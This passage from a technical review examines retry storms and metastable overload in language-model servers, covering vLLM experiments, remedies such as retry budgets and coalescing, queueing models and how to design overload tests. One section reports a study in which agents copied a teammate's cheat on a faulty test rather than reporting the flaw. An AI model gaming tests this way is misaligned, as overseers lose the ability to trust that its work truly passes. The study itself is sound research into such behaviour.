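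*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) gives another version of this story with different details. Pandey and Singh, who also wrote *ContinuityBench*, work for Metriqual, a company that sells a gateway. In this version, the provider is simulated, clients retry every second after a brief server error, and a quarter of the requests fail permanently. They claim that such waves of retries run up large bills because providers charge for partly finished answers, but they give no figures. The mechanism is believable, and they supply a script that simulates it, but this is still a developer's account of a fault in a test program. Every retry came from a fixed rule rather than a model's decision.

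The same catalogue includes a gateway fault that could easily be mistaken for a metastable failure. LiteLLM can count each customer's requests in progress and refuse new ones above a limit. In one version, the gateway never subtracted requests that failed at the provider. After enough provider errors, the count reached the limit and the gateway refused every new request even though none were in progress. A user had to clear the counter by hand. The failure outlasted its trigger, but no feedback loop sustained it, so reducing the load would not have helped.

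### Are agents gentler than scripts?

Some of this evidence suggests that agents are ordinary clients that create only mild load. An agent that waits for each answer before sending its next request forms a closed loop, which limits how long the queue can grow. Harnesses add further limits. Joshi's harness ends a turn after about 100 steps, each with one request to the model, and can also stop at a spending cap.

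A model can also read an error and stop, whereas a script would keep retrying until it reached its programmed limit. When the rate-limit message included an instruction to wait, each of the five models Xu and Wu tested as agents gave up in at least 89 per cent of trials. GPT-6 Astra, the largest model they tested from OpenAI's newest generation, also gave up in 94 per cent of trials after an expired-login error that included an instruction to run a terminal command. It had no terminal, but it had a login tool that would have solved the problem. Giving up this quickly annoys the user but does not harm an overloaded service.

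Even a persistent harness may send requests less often when calls fail than when they succeed. Joshi's 18 requests in 260 seconds average about one every 14 seconds, while a normal request took less than two seconds. In the study of MCP faults, the total number of tool calls did not change significantly when tools failed.

The opposing argument is that agents add loops that retry libraries cannot detect, because a reworded query or a request from a new sub-agent gets a full allowance of retries. Waiting for answers does little to limit the load if an agent has several sub-agents working at once. A limit of 100 steps also allows up to 2,700 attempts when each step can trigger 27. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, between 24.8 and 31.7 per cent of trials with a fault reached the step limit, compared with 23.2 per cent of trials without one.

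Extra recovery steps do not always help either. *ChromaFlow* (2026), an evaluation of a tool-using agent, found more mentions of timeouts with added recovery features than without them. It also describes retries against lasting errors as using up the agent's budget without giving the model new evidence.

The figures most favourable to agents come from faults that cleared after one failed call. In all of Xu and Wu's rate-limit trials, a second call would have succeeded, so their results cannot show what an agent does when the second and third calls also fail, as happens in an overload.

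One experiment by Woo and colleagues did keep the fault in place. A coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused every request. The agent sent an average of 7.7 requests with the model Qwen3-8B and 3.8 with the larger Qwen3-32B. When the researchers added a note saying that a retry could not fix the problem, it sent one. If agents reacted to timeouts in the same way, a multiplier of 3.8 would make any normal load above about 26 per cent of capacity unsafe, and a multiplier of 7.7 would make any load above about 13 per cent unsafe. These thresholds suggest a risk but are not reliable estimates, because the experiment covered only six tasks per model and a refusal is a clearer signal than a timeout.

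On present evidence, the fixed retry rules are the larger danger. If a model repeats 21 per cent of failed calls, as in the MCP study, and the repeats fail too, the model's repeats raise a multiplier of 27 to about 34. A model as persistent as the one behind the 3.8 figure would raise it above 100. Which result is closer to a real overload depends on how many times an agent calls a service that keeps timing out, and that measurement is missing.

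Both sides tend to overlook how similar the agents in a population can be. Thousands of them may run on the same model and read the same error text in the same minute. Changing one sentence in that text might determine whether they all stop or all retry together.

### A loop that needs no load

Agents can also draw one another into bad behaviour without overloading anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied cheating in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming tasks with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. They were told not to write code that merely produced the expected answer, but they were allowed to report the problem instead.

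Agents that saw a teammate's cheat often copied it. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Models differed a great deal, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The experiment closest to a test of metastability used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on the same problem for several rounds and saw the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents posted no warnings, cheating reached 30 per cent three rounds after it began to spread. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

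The spread of cheating fits parts of the definition of a metastable failure. There is a feedback loop, because every agent that copies a cheat shows it to six others. There is also a healthy state, since only 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256 that started with an empty record. But a metastable failure has to continue after its trigger is gone, and Vaid's planted agent never stopped cheating, so the spread could have depended on that agent throughout.

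Other results suggest that the effect fades when the setting changes. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In separate experiments, starting a new conversation seems to have removed most of the habit. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in 70 per cent of cases if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

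To test whether cheating can sustain itself, a researcher could let the planted agent cheat for one round, then replace it with an honest one and leave the problem unchanged. If cheating then stayed well above its level in networks that had never contained a cheater, the loop would have continued after its trigger was removed.

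## Retries against an overloaded language-model server

Zhang and Wang ran the closest test so far of whether retries can keep a service that agents depend on stuck in overload. They overloaded a language-model server for less than two minutes, returned the load to normal, and recorded which calls got an answer over the next twelve minutes. Their clients were simulated and retried failed calls by a fixed rule, as a client library or harness does, so no language model chose what to do after a failure.

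### How the server queues and aborts work

The server ran vLLM, an open-source program that serves a language model to many clients at once. New requests join a waiting queue. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM works in short steps, each of which runs the model once on a batch of requests. In each step, the server first continues the requests already in progress, then fills the remaining room in the batch from the queue, normally in order of arrival.

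Each request passes through two phases. In *prefill*, the server processes the prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In *decode*, it produces the remaining tokens, usually one per step. Prefill takes a lot of computation, so vLLM limits the number of tokens in a step and spreads a long prompt over several steps. Zhang and Wang used a limit of 8,192 tokens in most runs, at which a 12,000-token prompt would take at least two steps. The server can reuse cached work when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one.

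An *execution* is the work the server does for one attempt. When a client gives up, vLLM aborts the execution if the software between the client and the server passes on the disconnection. Otherwise, the execution runs to its end with nobody waiting. With *coalescing*, a proxy between the clients and the server can also keep the execution running and join the client's next attempt to it, so the retry adds no new work.

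Servers in production do sometimes keep working on requests after the clients have stopped waiting. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, analysed 156 serious incidents at Microsoft over three months. Timeouts inside the model-serving software caused roughly a quarter of them. In one case, the front end reported timeouts for long requests that the back-end machines later completed. Their account covers timeouts and wasted work, not retry storms, but this kind of waste can contribute to a retry storm.

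vLLM itself used to have this fault. In a proposed change to the program, njhill (2024) reported that streamed chat requests kept running after the client had disconnected, and that the server still processed the prompts of cancelled requests in its queue. The developer warned that this made overload worse, because clients time out more often when the server is overloaded. The project adopted the repair within four days.

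Even when a request is aborted quickly, the graphics processor (GPU) completes any steps already sent to it. vLLM keeps the GPU busy by preparing the next step while the current one is running, so up to two steps of an execution may already have been sent when the abort arrives. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, measured the effect on an agent that replaces one request with another. When the old request had a long prompt, the new one waited 3.21 seconds before the server could start on it.

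### The experiment

Zhang and Wang used one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, and three open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first measured each model's capacity by raising the load in stages until the queue began to grow. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, calls arrived at 3.39 a second in the last stage and the queue grew by 0.61 a second, so the server was completing 2.78 calls a second.

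Each main run began with two minutes of load at 0.6 times capacity. The load then rose to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds and returned to 0.6 for 720 seconds. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this meant about 800 calls during the surge and 1,200 after it. New calls arrived in an open loop, so their rate did not depend on whether earlier calls had finished.

Each prompt was about 12,000 random tokens, and the first 2,000 were the same in every prompt. Answers averaged about 400 tokens. These lengths are close to the averages in a record of real conversations. A client gave up on an attempt after 120 seconds. With retries on, it tried again up to three times, each time after a random pause of 0.25 to 3 seconds.

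Zhang and Wang counted a call as answered if the client received the whole response within 840 seconds of the call's planned start, and as on time if the whole response arrived within 120 seconds. They considered service recovered once the server answered at least 98 per cent of new calls on time in each of two consecutive minutes and the queue was nearly empty. They routed the traffic through their own proxy, which could pass disconnections on to vLLM or withhold them, so they could switch retries and cancellation on and off separately.

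### What happened after the surge

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, over three runs of each combination.

| Retries | Cancellation | Calls made after the surge that got an answer | Time until service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75% | 480–540 seconds |
| Off | On | 89–91% | 360 seconds |
| On | Off | 0% | No recovery in 720 seconds |
| On | On | 13–15% | No recovery in 720 seconds |

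Even without retries, calls kept failing after the surge until the wait in the queue fell below the deadline. The surge left about 182 seconds of queued work, and at normal load the server had only 40% of its capacity free to clear it. Service returned to normal after eight or nine minutes.

With retries on and cancellation off, the server never got back to useful work. From two minutes after the surge onwards, it completed executions at 95 to 98 per cent of its capacity, but none finished in time for a client who had called after the surge. Each of those calls led to four executions, three of them retries.

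Most of the server's effort goes to clients who have left. Cancelling their requests helped service recover two to three minutes sooner, but only when clients did not retry. With retries, the rate of completed executions fell below 1 per cent of capacity, far lower than without cancellation. Only 13 to 15 per cent of calls got an answer, and most of those answers came after the twelve minutes were over, when new calls had stopped arriving.

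The other two models behaved the same way. All their runs recovered with retries off, and none did with retries on. With retries and cancellation on, 28 to 38 per cent of the calls made after the surge got an answer. Zhang and Wang also repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with short prompts of 3,000 tokens in half the calls, and again cancellation alone did not restore service.

Whether the storm started depended on the height of the surge. In separate runs, Zhang and Wang kept cancellation off and varied only that height. Each cell below gives the share of post-surge calls that were answered, followed by the time until recovery.

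| Model | Retries | 1.5 times capacity (54 seconds of backlog) | 2 times capacity (107 seconds) | 2.7 times capacity (182 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Off | 100%, 240 s | 95%, 360 s | 74%, 540 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | On | 100%, 240 s | 38%, none | 0%, none |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 100%, 240 s | 97%, 360 s | 75%, 540 s |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 100%, 240 s | 100%, 540 s | 0%, none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Off | 100%, 240 s | 98%, 360 s | 78%, 540 s |
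| Llama-3.1-8B | On | 100%, 240 s | 100%, 480 s | 0%, none |

As the backlog condition predicts, retries did not change these figures after the smallest surge, and every model failed after the largest surge when retries were on.

In the middle column, retries on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B meant that every call got an answer, compared with 97 and 98 per cent without them, but recovery took two or three minutes longer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same retry rule cut the share of calls answered from 95 to 38 per cent after a surge of the same relative size. Each cell is a single run, so the difference between models may be due to chance. Even so, an operator who had seen only the first two results would have concluded that retries were safe.

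### Why cancelling abandoned work did not help

Zhang and Wang traced each attempt through vLLM's scheduler, and every abort they recorded took effect within half a second of the client leaving, so slow cancellation was not the reason. The timing of the retries is a better explanation.

With retries on, attempts arrive at about 2.4 times capacity, so the queue grows. Cancellation removes each attempt 120 seconds after the client sent it, so the queue stops growing once it holds about 120 seconds of arrivals. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that is roughly 800 attempts, and the measured queue was within 2 per cent of this.

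In such a queue, the attempt at the front is always the oldest, at nearly 120 seconds. The server starts on its prompt shortly before the client times out, but a complete answer takes a median of 4.5 seconds even when the server is lightly loaded. The client disconnects, vLLM aborts the execution, and within three seconds the same call is at the back of the queue, where it will wait almost 120 seconds again.

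The traces fit this account closely. Among retries that the server started, the median one began less than half a second before its deadline and about 120 seconds after the previous attempt was aborted. The median aborted execution had not finished its first step. About a quarter of the retries never started, so the server did no prompt processing for them. Cancellation therefore saved some work, but the server used that time on other attempts that were equally close to their deadlines.

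As a result, 84 to 85 per cent of the prompt tokens that vLLM computed were for executions it later aborted. Zhang and Wang found that these executions also took 72 to 78 per cent of the server's time. More than half of the wasted tokens belonged to steps that were already on their way to the GPU when vLLM aborted the execution.

With smaller steps, an abort can take effect sooner. Zhang and Wang tried a limit of 2,048 tokens per step instead of 8,192. The share of wasted work that an abort could not stop fell from about half to a quarter, and the share of calls answered after the surge rose from 13–16 per cent to 22–24 per cent. Service still did not recover, and aborted executions still accounted for 79–81 per cent of the prompt work. Retries still reached the GPU just before their deadlines, so faster aborts solve only a small part of the problem.

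Retries also took no less computation than first attempts, even though the server had already received the same prompts. Apart from the first execution in each run, every execution that the server started reused only the 2,000 tokens that all prompts had in common, so no retry benefited from the server's work on the previous attempt.

Zhang and Wang say only that the timing is "consistent with" a loop of this kind, because they did not change the timing alone and observe the result. One of their comparisons of remedies comes close to that test, and its result supports their interpretation.

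### A counter that leaves out the wasted work

vLLM publishes a running total of the prompt tokens it has processed, and an operator might reasonably use it to judge how busy the server is. vLLM's *Metrics*, the project's description of these measurements, explains that the server counts a prompt's tokens when its prefill completes. If a client leaves before then, the total includes nothing for that prompt, however much of it the GPU has computed.

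This hardly matters in normal operation. During the storm, with cancellation on, the total omitted about half of the prompt tokens that the server computed over the whole run, and 86 to 94 per cent of those it computed in the last four minutes. The figure therefore falls as the waste grows. The vLLM document mentions that a common use for its metrics is automated scaling, in which a program adds or removes servers according to load. A program that relied on this total could remove servers in the middle of an overload.

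vLLM keeps a second total that shows the gap. It adds the length of each prompt when vLLM admits the prompt to the running batch, and its name refers to queries of the prefix cache. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with retries and cancellation on, the first total rose by 63 to 68 per cent less than the second during the twelve minutes after the surge. On the other two models, it rose by 21 to 48 per cent less. Neither the proxy nor the clients used the misleading first total, so it did not cause any of the failures in the experiment.

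### Who gets an answer under each remedy

Several remedies restored service while clients kept retrying, but they differed in which callers got answers. The difference was clearest among calls made during the surge. With no remedy, about half of those calls got an answer, mainly because the early ones arrived before the backlog built up.

| Remedy (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | Did service recover? | Surge calls that got an answer |
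|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% |
| Limit of 100 requests in the server | Yes | 41% |
| Newest first, with a limit at the proxy and cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |
| Coalescing | Yes | 100% |
| Coalescing with cancellation delayed by 10 seconds | Yes | 100% |

These results come from separate sets of runs, each with its own baseline. The baselines were so alike that comparing the rows is reasonable.

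**Retry budget.** A retry budget caps retries as a share of first attempts. Here the proxy allowed one retry for every ten first attempts over the previous minute. It refused the rest, 93 to 95 per cent of all retries, and gave each refused client an estimate of how long to wait. Refusing them removed the extra load, so service recovered. But the surge calls all needed their retries at about the same time, when the budget allowed almost none, so they did no better than with no remedy.

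Later calls did much better, and 78 to 82 per cent of those made at least two minutes after the surge got an answer on time. Adding cancellation raised this to more than 99 per cent, probably because it removed abandoned surge calls that were ahead of them in the queue. Cancellation is therefore useful once something else limits the retries.

The budget's waiting estimates caused some of the failures. If the estimate was above 120 seconds, the client gave up at once, as OpenAI's Python library does. This happened to between 40 and 70 per cent of the later unanswered calls.

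**Coalescing.** Suppose a surge call will reach the front of the queue after 170 seconds, but its client gives up at 120 seconds and retries a moment later. The proxy finds the original call still waiting and joins the retry to it instead of creating a second execution. The call keeps its place in the queue, and the client gets the answer on its second attempt.

The proxy joined at least 99 per cent of retries to existing work in this way. Every call from the surge onwards eventually got an answer, though nearly half of the surge calls got it after the first 120 seconds. Of the calls made two minutes or more after the surge, 83 to 90 per cent got an answer on time and the rest got one late. The retry budget without cancellation did worse on both measures. Coalescing and the budget also restored service on the other two models.

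Coalescing reduced the number of executions per call, although clients still sent several attempts per call. The load condition therefore needs to count executions when a proxy can join attempts together. Across the whole study, 80 of 137 runs recovered, and in all 80 the proxy created executions more slowly than the server could complete them. However, keeping the rate below capacity did not always lead to recovery. One run at 0.98 times capacity stayed stuck, presumably because so little capacity was left to clear the backlog.

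**Limits on the queue.** vLLM can refuse new requests when too many are waiting or running. With a limit of 100 requests, about 36 seconds of work, service recovered within two minutes of the surge, the earliest the definition allows. Refused clients used up their four attempts within seconds, and 477 calls failed in each run, nearly all of them from the surge. A higher limit of 338, a full deadline's worth of work, gave mixed results.

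Limiting the proxy to 100 outstanding executions did not work as well, even with cancellation on. The proxy held the remaining requests in its own queue, so the same long wait happened there instead. Zhang and Wang then had the proxy refuse any attempt that it estimated would miss its deadline. This still let in slightly more work than the server could complete, and service did not recover.

Service recovered when the proxy was set to forward the newest request first once more than 50 were waiting. With this change, 93 to 94 per cent of surge calls got an answer, though many were late. Serving requests in order of arrival, with the same limit and the same cancellation, had left the server stuck.

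This comparison is the best support for Zhang and Wang's explanation of the loop, because the order of service affects how old an attempt is when the server starts it. It is also relevant to Farahbakhsh and colleagues' argument about the order of work, although their rule was to serve first attempts before retries. Reordering determined whether this real server recovered, but only when combined with cancellation and a limit at the proxy.

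### Why immediate cancellation defeats coalescing

Combining cancellation, meant to stop useless work, with coalescing, meant to absorb retries, failed in the experiment. When a client disconnected, the proxy immediately signalled vLLM, which aborted the execution. The retry arrived up to three seconds later, when there was no longer an execution for it to join. The proxy joined no retries, vLLM aborted more than 6,000 executions in each run, and service did not recover.

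A client that will return in two seconds looks the same when it disconnects as one that has left for good. The AI SDK's *Abort and resumable streams*, a help page for a toolkit used to build AI applications, covers this problem for web users who refresh a page while an answer is being written. The refresh closes the connection, and if the application passes the disconnection on to the model, it cancels the answer that the refreshed page is meant to resume.

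Zhang and Wang solved this by making the proxy wait 10 seconds before cancelling, longer than the longest pause before a retry. The proxy then joined 99.6 per cent of retries, and every call from the surge onwards got an answer. But the clients always came back in time, so the proxy never cancelled anything, and the runs do not show how well the delay works when some clients have left. Of the calls made two minutes or more after the surge, delayed cancellation answered about 89 per cent on time and the rest late, while the retry budget with cancellation answered over 99 per cent on time.

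The choice between coalescing and a budget depends on how useful a late answer is. An agent halfway through a long task may be unable to continue without the result, so it would gain from coalescing. In a live chat, the user has probably closed the window by the time a late answer arrives, so a budget that lets some calls fail and keeps the rest fast may work better.

The proxy can also combine a retry budget with joining retries to existing work, if it looks for that work before charging a retry to the budget. When it checked the budget first, it refused more than 1,100 retries in each run, over half of which could have joined an execution still in progress. When it looked for existing work first, it refused no retries and every call got an answer.

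Coalescing also needs a reliable way to recognise two attempts as the same call. OpenAI's Python library numbers its retries, but the numbers do not identify the call. If the developer adds a label for the call as a header, the library resends it with each retry. If several proxies split the traffic without sharing their records, a retry may reach one that has no record of the first attempt.

### How far the results reach to agents

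The experiment shows that ordinary retries can hold a real language-model server in a failed state for at least twelve minutes. Zhang and Wang tested one version of one server program on a single GPU, with one deadline and one retry rule. They ran most settings two to four times. The consistency of those runs is reassuring where the outcome was clear, but less informative near the boundary.

The clients set a deadline of 120 seconds for the whole attempt. OpenAI's library instead waits by default up to 600 seconds for each new piece of data, so a streamed answer never times out while data keeps arriving. Zhang and Wang cite a practitioner's load test on the same type of GPU in which clients gave up after eight seconds and retries raised the load by 35 per cent.

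How calls arrive matters as much. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the closed-loop limit worked out earlier is about 330 outstanding calls. A population of agents that stayed below that limit could not have built up the queue of roughly 800 attempts.

Real agent prompts could change the result in either direction. In the sessions that Lu and colleagues replayed, 98 per cent of a prompt's tokens had been in the previous call. If those tokens are still in the server's cache, little computation remains, so an attempt might finish even when it starts late. But the cache pressure described earlier can do great harm even without retries. After the load doubled for ten minutes, the server satisfactorily completed only 17 of the sessions that started in the next hour, compared with 138 without the surge.

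The remedies are harder to apply when agents replan. Every retry in the experiment was an exact copy of the first attempt, and the proxy joined retries by the call's label and settings. A reworded request would bypass both coalescing and the retry budget. If the proxy joined it to the old work by label alone, the agent would get the answer to a question it had dropped.

Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA offer a partial solution for such changed requests. Their modified vLLM immediately stops the output of the old request but keeps the processed part of the prompt that the new one shares with it. In paired tests, this cut the wait for the first token by a median of 17 per cent. Each change of plan therefore makes less work for the server, but the method doesn't limit how many changes a population of agents can make while the server is overloaded.

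## Testing whether a short overload becomes lasting

To find out whether a service can get stuck in overload, an operator has to overload it on purpose, restore the normal load and watch whether it recovers. One test proves little, because the outcome depends on the load, the deadline, the retry rule, the queue's limit and the size of the trigger, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Alvaro and colleagues note that a single load test can take a day or more to set up and run. It makes sense to search first with models that run quickly and to save the real tests for the settings where the models predict lasting overload.

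### Narrowing the search with models

Isaacs and colleagues go from a mathematical model to a real test in four steps. The first three steps use the same short description of the system, which lists its servers, queue limits, call rates, deadlines and retries. For each request, the description includes only how long the server takes to process it, not its content.

| Step | What it includes | Time per analysis |
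|---|---|---|
| Queueing model | Average rates of arrival, completion and retry | Seconds |
| Simulator | Individual requests, timers and retries | Minutes |
| Emulator | Real machines and network software, with a server that sleeps instead of working | Hours |
| Stress test | The real service | Hours or more |

The queueing model tracks the number of requests in the system and the number waiting to be retried. For any pair of these values, it gives the direction in which both are most likely to change. In milliseconds, a program can draw these directions as a map of arrows. The arrows lead back to an empty queue from one region of the map and to a full queue from the other.

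In Isaacs and colleagues' example, a server can complete 10 requests a second and receives 5. Clients give up after five seconds and retry up to five times, and the queue holds 150 requests. The arrows change direction at about 40 queued requests if at least 30 more are waiting to be retried. The backlog condition gives a similar figure of 50 queued requests, which the server would take five seconds to clear, as long as clients are willing to wait.

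Isaacs and colleagues then checked the prediction with the simulator, which models each request individually. They ran it for five simulated minutes at normal load, ten minutes at 15 requests a second and thirty more at normal load. The service stayed overloaded when the queue had room for 150 requests but recovered when it had room for 35. A queue of 35 takes only 3.5 seconds to clear, so the server can answer almost every request it accepts before the client gives up.

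The emulator reproduced the failure, but after the surge the share of requests that were retries was 20 per cent higher than in the simulator. The researchers did not yet know why. Differences like this are why there are several steps, since each one shows what the simpler one before it left out.

For the last step, the tools give engineers one combination of settings and load that should make the real service fail. Isaacs and colleagues found that operators value being able to cause a single metastable failure on demand, even without knowing all the conditions that lead to one. They also say the modelling has little practical value until a test on the real system confirms it, but they report no results from such a test.

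### What the formal analysis can predict

Alvaro and colleagues define the queueing model as metastable if it has two or more groups of states and moves between them far more slowly than it settles into one of them from any other state. For a service with retries, the queue is nearly empty in one group and full in the other.

They also prove that a full queue in their model always drains eventually, so the useful prediction is how long it takes to drain. That time rises steeply once the queue can hold more than about a deadline's worth of work.

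Their main example has a capacity of 10 requests a second, a load of 9.5, a nine-second deadline, three retries and room for 100 requests. They changed one setting at a time and found metastable behaviour in these ranges:

- queue limits above about 90 requests
- loads between 9 and 10.5 requests a second
- capacities between 9.5 and 10.5 requests a second
- deadlines between 5 and 10 seconds

An operator could wrongly conclude that any load below 90 per cent of capacity is safe. With three retries, the load condition guarantees safety only below 25 per cent. The range is probably so narrow because a full queue of 100 requests takes ten seconds to clear, barely longer than the deadline, so many calls still succeed. In the example from Isaacs and colleagues, a full queue takes three times the deadline to clear, and the service gets stuck at half its capacity. The ranges hold for one configuration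 and need recalculating for any other.

A second example shows how little load can sustain an overload when one service waits for another. The first server receives one request every two seconds and has 32 threads, each of which passes one request at a time to a second server and waits. The second server can complete 2.8 requests a second, so it normally uses 18 per cent of its capacity. But with five retries at one layer and three at the other, each request could generate up to 24 attempts, for a total of 12 attempts a second. If all 32 threads are waiting, the second server has at least 11 seconds of work in its queue, which is longer than the five-second deadline.

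Further analysis of this pair gave a mixing time of ten million seconds, or almost four months, although its arrow map looks stable at first glance. The mixing time is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the model. Agents often create this arrangement, because a harness may wait for a tool that is waiting for a language model.

The queueing model has to be fitted to the simulator before its numbers are reliable. It replaces individual timers and retry counts with average rates, and its first predictions for the main example were clearly off. After Alvaro and colleagues fitted it to 200 simulated runs, its predictions closely matched the simulator's results. The fitted model used a deadline of 10.54 seconds instead of the actual nine, so its settings no longer correspond exactly to the quantities they are named after.

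The analysis is weakest on retry policies. The published experiments never vary the number of retries. Because the model treats retries as an average flow, it cannot compare two policies that send the same number of retries at different times, though the simulator can. Neither the model nor the simulator includes a client that reads an error and decides to do something else, so an engineer would have to measure how often agents repeat a call, switch tools or stop, and then add those rates.

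### Designing the overload test

A test on a real service, or on a full copy of it, can follow these steps:

1. Measure the service's capacity with retries off.
2. Write down what will count as recovery, before seeing any results.
3. Run the service at normal load until its figures are steady.
4. Apply the trigger for a fixed time.
5. Return to exactly the same normal load and keep watching.
6. Repeat the run with retries off, using the same arrival times.

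The last step is to run a control, because without one a tester cannot tell a retry storm from a long queue that is slowly draining. Zhang and Wang replayed the same calls for each setting, and started a fresh server and proxy each time so that nothing left over from one run could affect the next.

Suppose a service can complete 10 calls a second and normally receives 7, and its clients wait up to 60 seconds. The tester raises the load to 20 calls a second for 120 seconds. The queue grows by 10 calls a second and reaches 1,200, which is 120 seconds of work. After the surge, with retries off, the service completes three more calls a second than it receives, so it clears the queue in 400 seconds. New calls begin to succeed after 200 seconds, when the queue has fallen to 600 calls and the wait to 60 seconds.

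Now suppose each client retries once, as soon as it gives up. All calls from the second half of the surge time out, and their retries arrive during the minute after the surge.

| Seconds since the surge ended | Attempts waiting, retries off | Attempts waiting, one retry per call |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 60 | 1,020 | 2,220 |
| 200 | 600 | 2,780 |
| 400 | 0 | 3,580 |

After the first minute, the service receives 14 attempts a second and can complete 10, so the queue keeps growing.

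The tester has to keep watching well beyond the 400 seconds that recovery takes without retries. At a normal load of 9 calls a second, the same backlog takes 1,200 seconds to clear even without retries, and new calls keep failing for the first 600. A tester who stopped then would have seen no new call succeed and could mistake the slow recovery for a metastable failure.

A reasonable minimum observation time is three times the drain time, which means 20 minutes at a load of 7 and an hour at a load of 9. If the service has not recovered by then, the test shows only that it did not recover within that time. Zhang and Wang report their results this way. They watched for 720 seconds, when the backlog alone needed about 455 seconds to drain.

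The recovery criterion should cover the calls, the queue and the retries. For this service, it might require that at least 98 per cent of new calls get an answer within 60 seconds, the queue is nearly empty and attempts per call are back to normal. All three conditions should hold until the observation ends, because a service can seem to recover and then fail again.

A 66-second surge would make the example service recover temporarily and then fail for good. By calculation, new calls start to succeed 20 seconds after the surge ends, but 40 seconds later the retries from the surge arrive and new calls fail for about 47 seconds. They then succeed for 23 seconds before failing permanently. A test that stopped at the first good half-minute would wrongly record a recovery. Zhang and Wang's rule of two good minutes in a row would avoid that mistake here, but it might not catch a slower cycle, such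 as the rise and fall in the number of active servers that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe.

### Why small disturbances mislead

Deliberately overloading a live service is risky, so an operator may prefer to disturb it slightly and time its recovery. Researchers in ecology and climate science use a similar method. Morr, Kuehn and Datseris (2025), in *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems*, explain that many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called *critical slowing down*. They also warn that many theoretical and practical problems make this effect hard to use on real systems.

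Slow recovery is a sign that a queue has little spare capacity. A backlog of 300 calls clears in 100 seconds at a load of 7 but takes 300 seconds at a load of 9. The recovery time gives no information about the retry loop, because this backlog delays calls by only 30 seconds and clients wait 60 before timing out. At a load of 7, recovery takes 100 seconds whether clients retry once, ten times or never. It would still take 100 seconds with a 35-second deadline, although a much smaller surge could then cause a lasting failure than with the 60-second deadline.

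The next table gives the calculated recovery times for the example service after surges of 20 calls a second. The calculation treats calls as a steady flow, so the boundary between recovery and lasting overload would be less exact in a real service.

| Length of surge | Time until the queue is empty, retries off | Time until the queue is empty, one retry per call |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |
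| 55 seconds | 183 seconds | 183 seconds |
| 65 seconds | 217 seconds | about 340 seconds |
| 70 seconds | 233 seconds | Never |
| 120 seconds | 400 seconds | Never |

The first two surges would suggest that retries are harmless. Zhang and Wang's smallest surge gave the same false reassurance on a real server.

Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013) argued in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm* that the usual way of judging stability is too local because it considers only small disturbances. They proposed *basin stability*, which measures how large a range of disturbed states leads back to normal. Morr and colleagues define it as the probability that a system returns after a disturbance drawn from a chosen set. They also describe the *minimal critical shock*, the smallest disturbance from which a system might not return.

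Both ideas apply loosely to a service. For surges of 20 calls a second, the example service's minimal critical shock lasts about 66 seconds. To estimate its basin stability, an operator could list the surges and slowdowns that past incidents make plausible, test a sample of them and count how many the service survives.

Recovery time becomes a useful warning if the tester compares runs with and without retries. After the 65-second surge, the service recovers in both cases but takes more than 50% longer when clients retry. Two of Zhang and Wang's three models showed a similar gap after their middle surge. If the gap widens as surges get longer, that suggests the boundary between recovery and lasting overload is near.

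The tester should vary the trigger's length as well as its call rate. A surge of 20 calls a second for 70 seconds brings in 700 more calls than the service can complete, and so does a surge of 11 calls a second for 700 seconds. With retries on, 700 attempts are waiting when the short surge ends and 1,140 when the long one ends, because only the long surge lasts long enough for retries to arrive before it ends.

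Loss of capacity needs its own tests because, if the service stops completely, clients time out after 60 seconds even though only 42 seconds of work has built up. Once the tester has found a trigger that the service survives and a slightly larger one that it does not, they can run several tests with triggers between those two sizes to see how much the outcome depends on chance.

### Other ways to get a wrong answer

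Many load generators wait for an answer before they send the next call, which makes the test a closed loop. With 400 simulated clients that each make one call at a time, the example service would always pass, because no call could wait longer than 40 seconds. The same service could fail in production, where new calls keep arriving before earlier ones are answered. An open-loop generator, which sends calls without waiting for answers, exaggerates the danger if the real clients are agents that do wait. The test should match how calls arrive in production, including how many each agent can make at once.

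Some measurements can also hide the failure, such as the vLLM counter that leaves out unfinished prompts, or a count of completed requests, which includes requests whose clients have stopped waiting. The safest figure is the share of calls that got an answer in time, measured at the client. The server's records then show how many executions it started for each call.

If every simulated client sends the same prompt, a language-model server can reuse cached work, so it seems to have more capacity than it would with real users. Zhang and Wang avoided this by using mostly random prompts.

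A recorded trace of agent activity has a different weakness, because it contains the calls that agents made when their tools were working. During an overload, a program replaying the trace can repeat those calls by a fixed rule, but it cannot reword a query, switch to another tool or start a sub-agent. It also makes later calls that a real agent would have dropped after an earlier one failed. The replayed load could therefore be too low or too high, and the only way to tell which is to run live agents.

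### Tests with live agents

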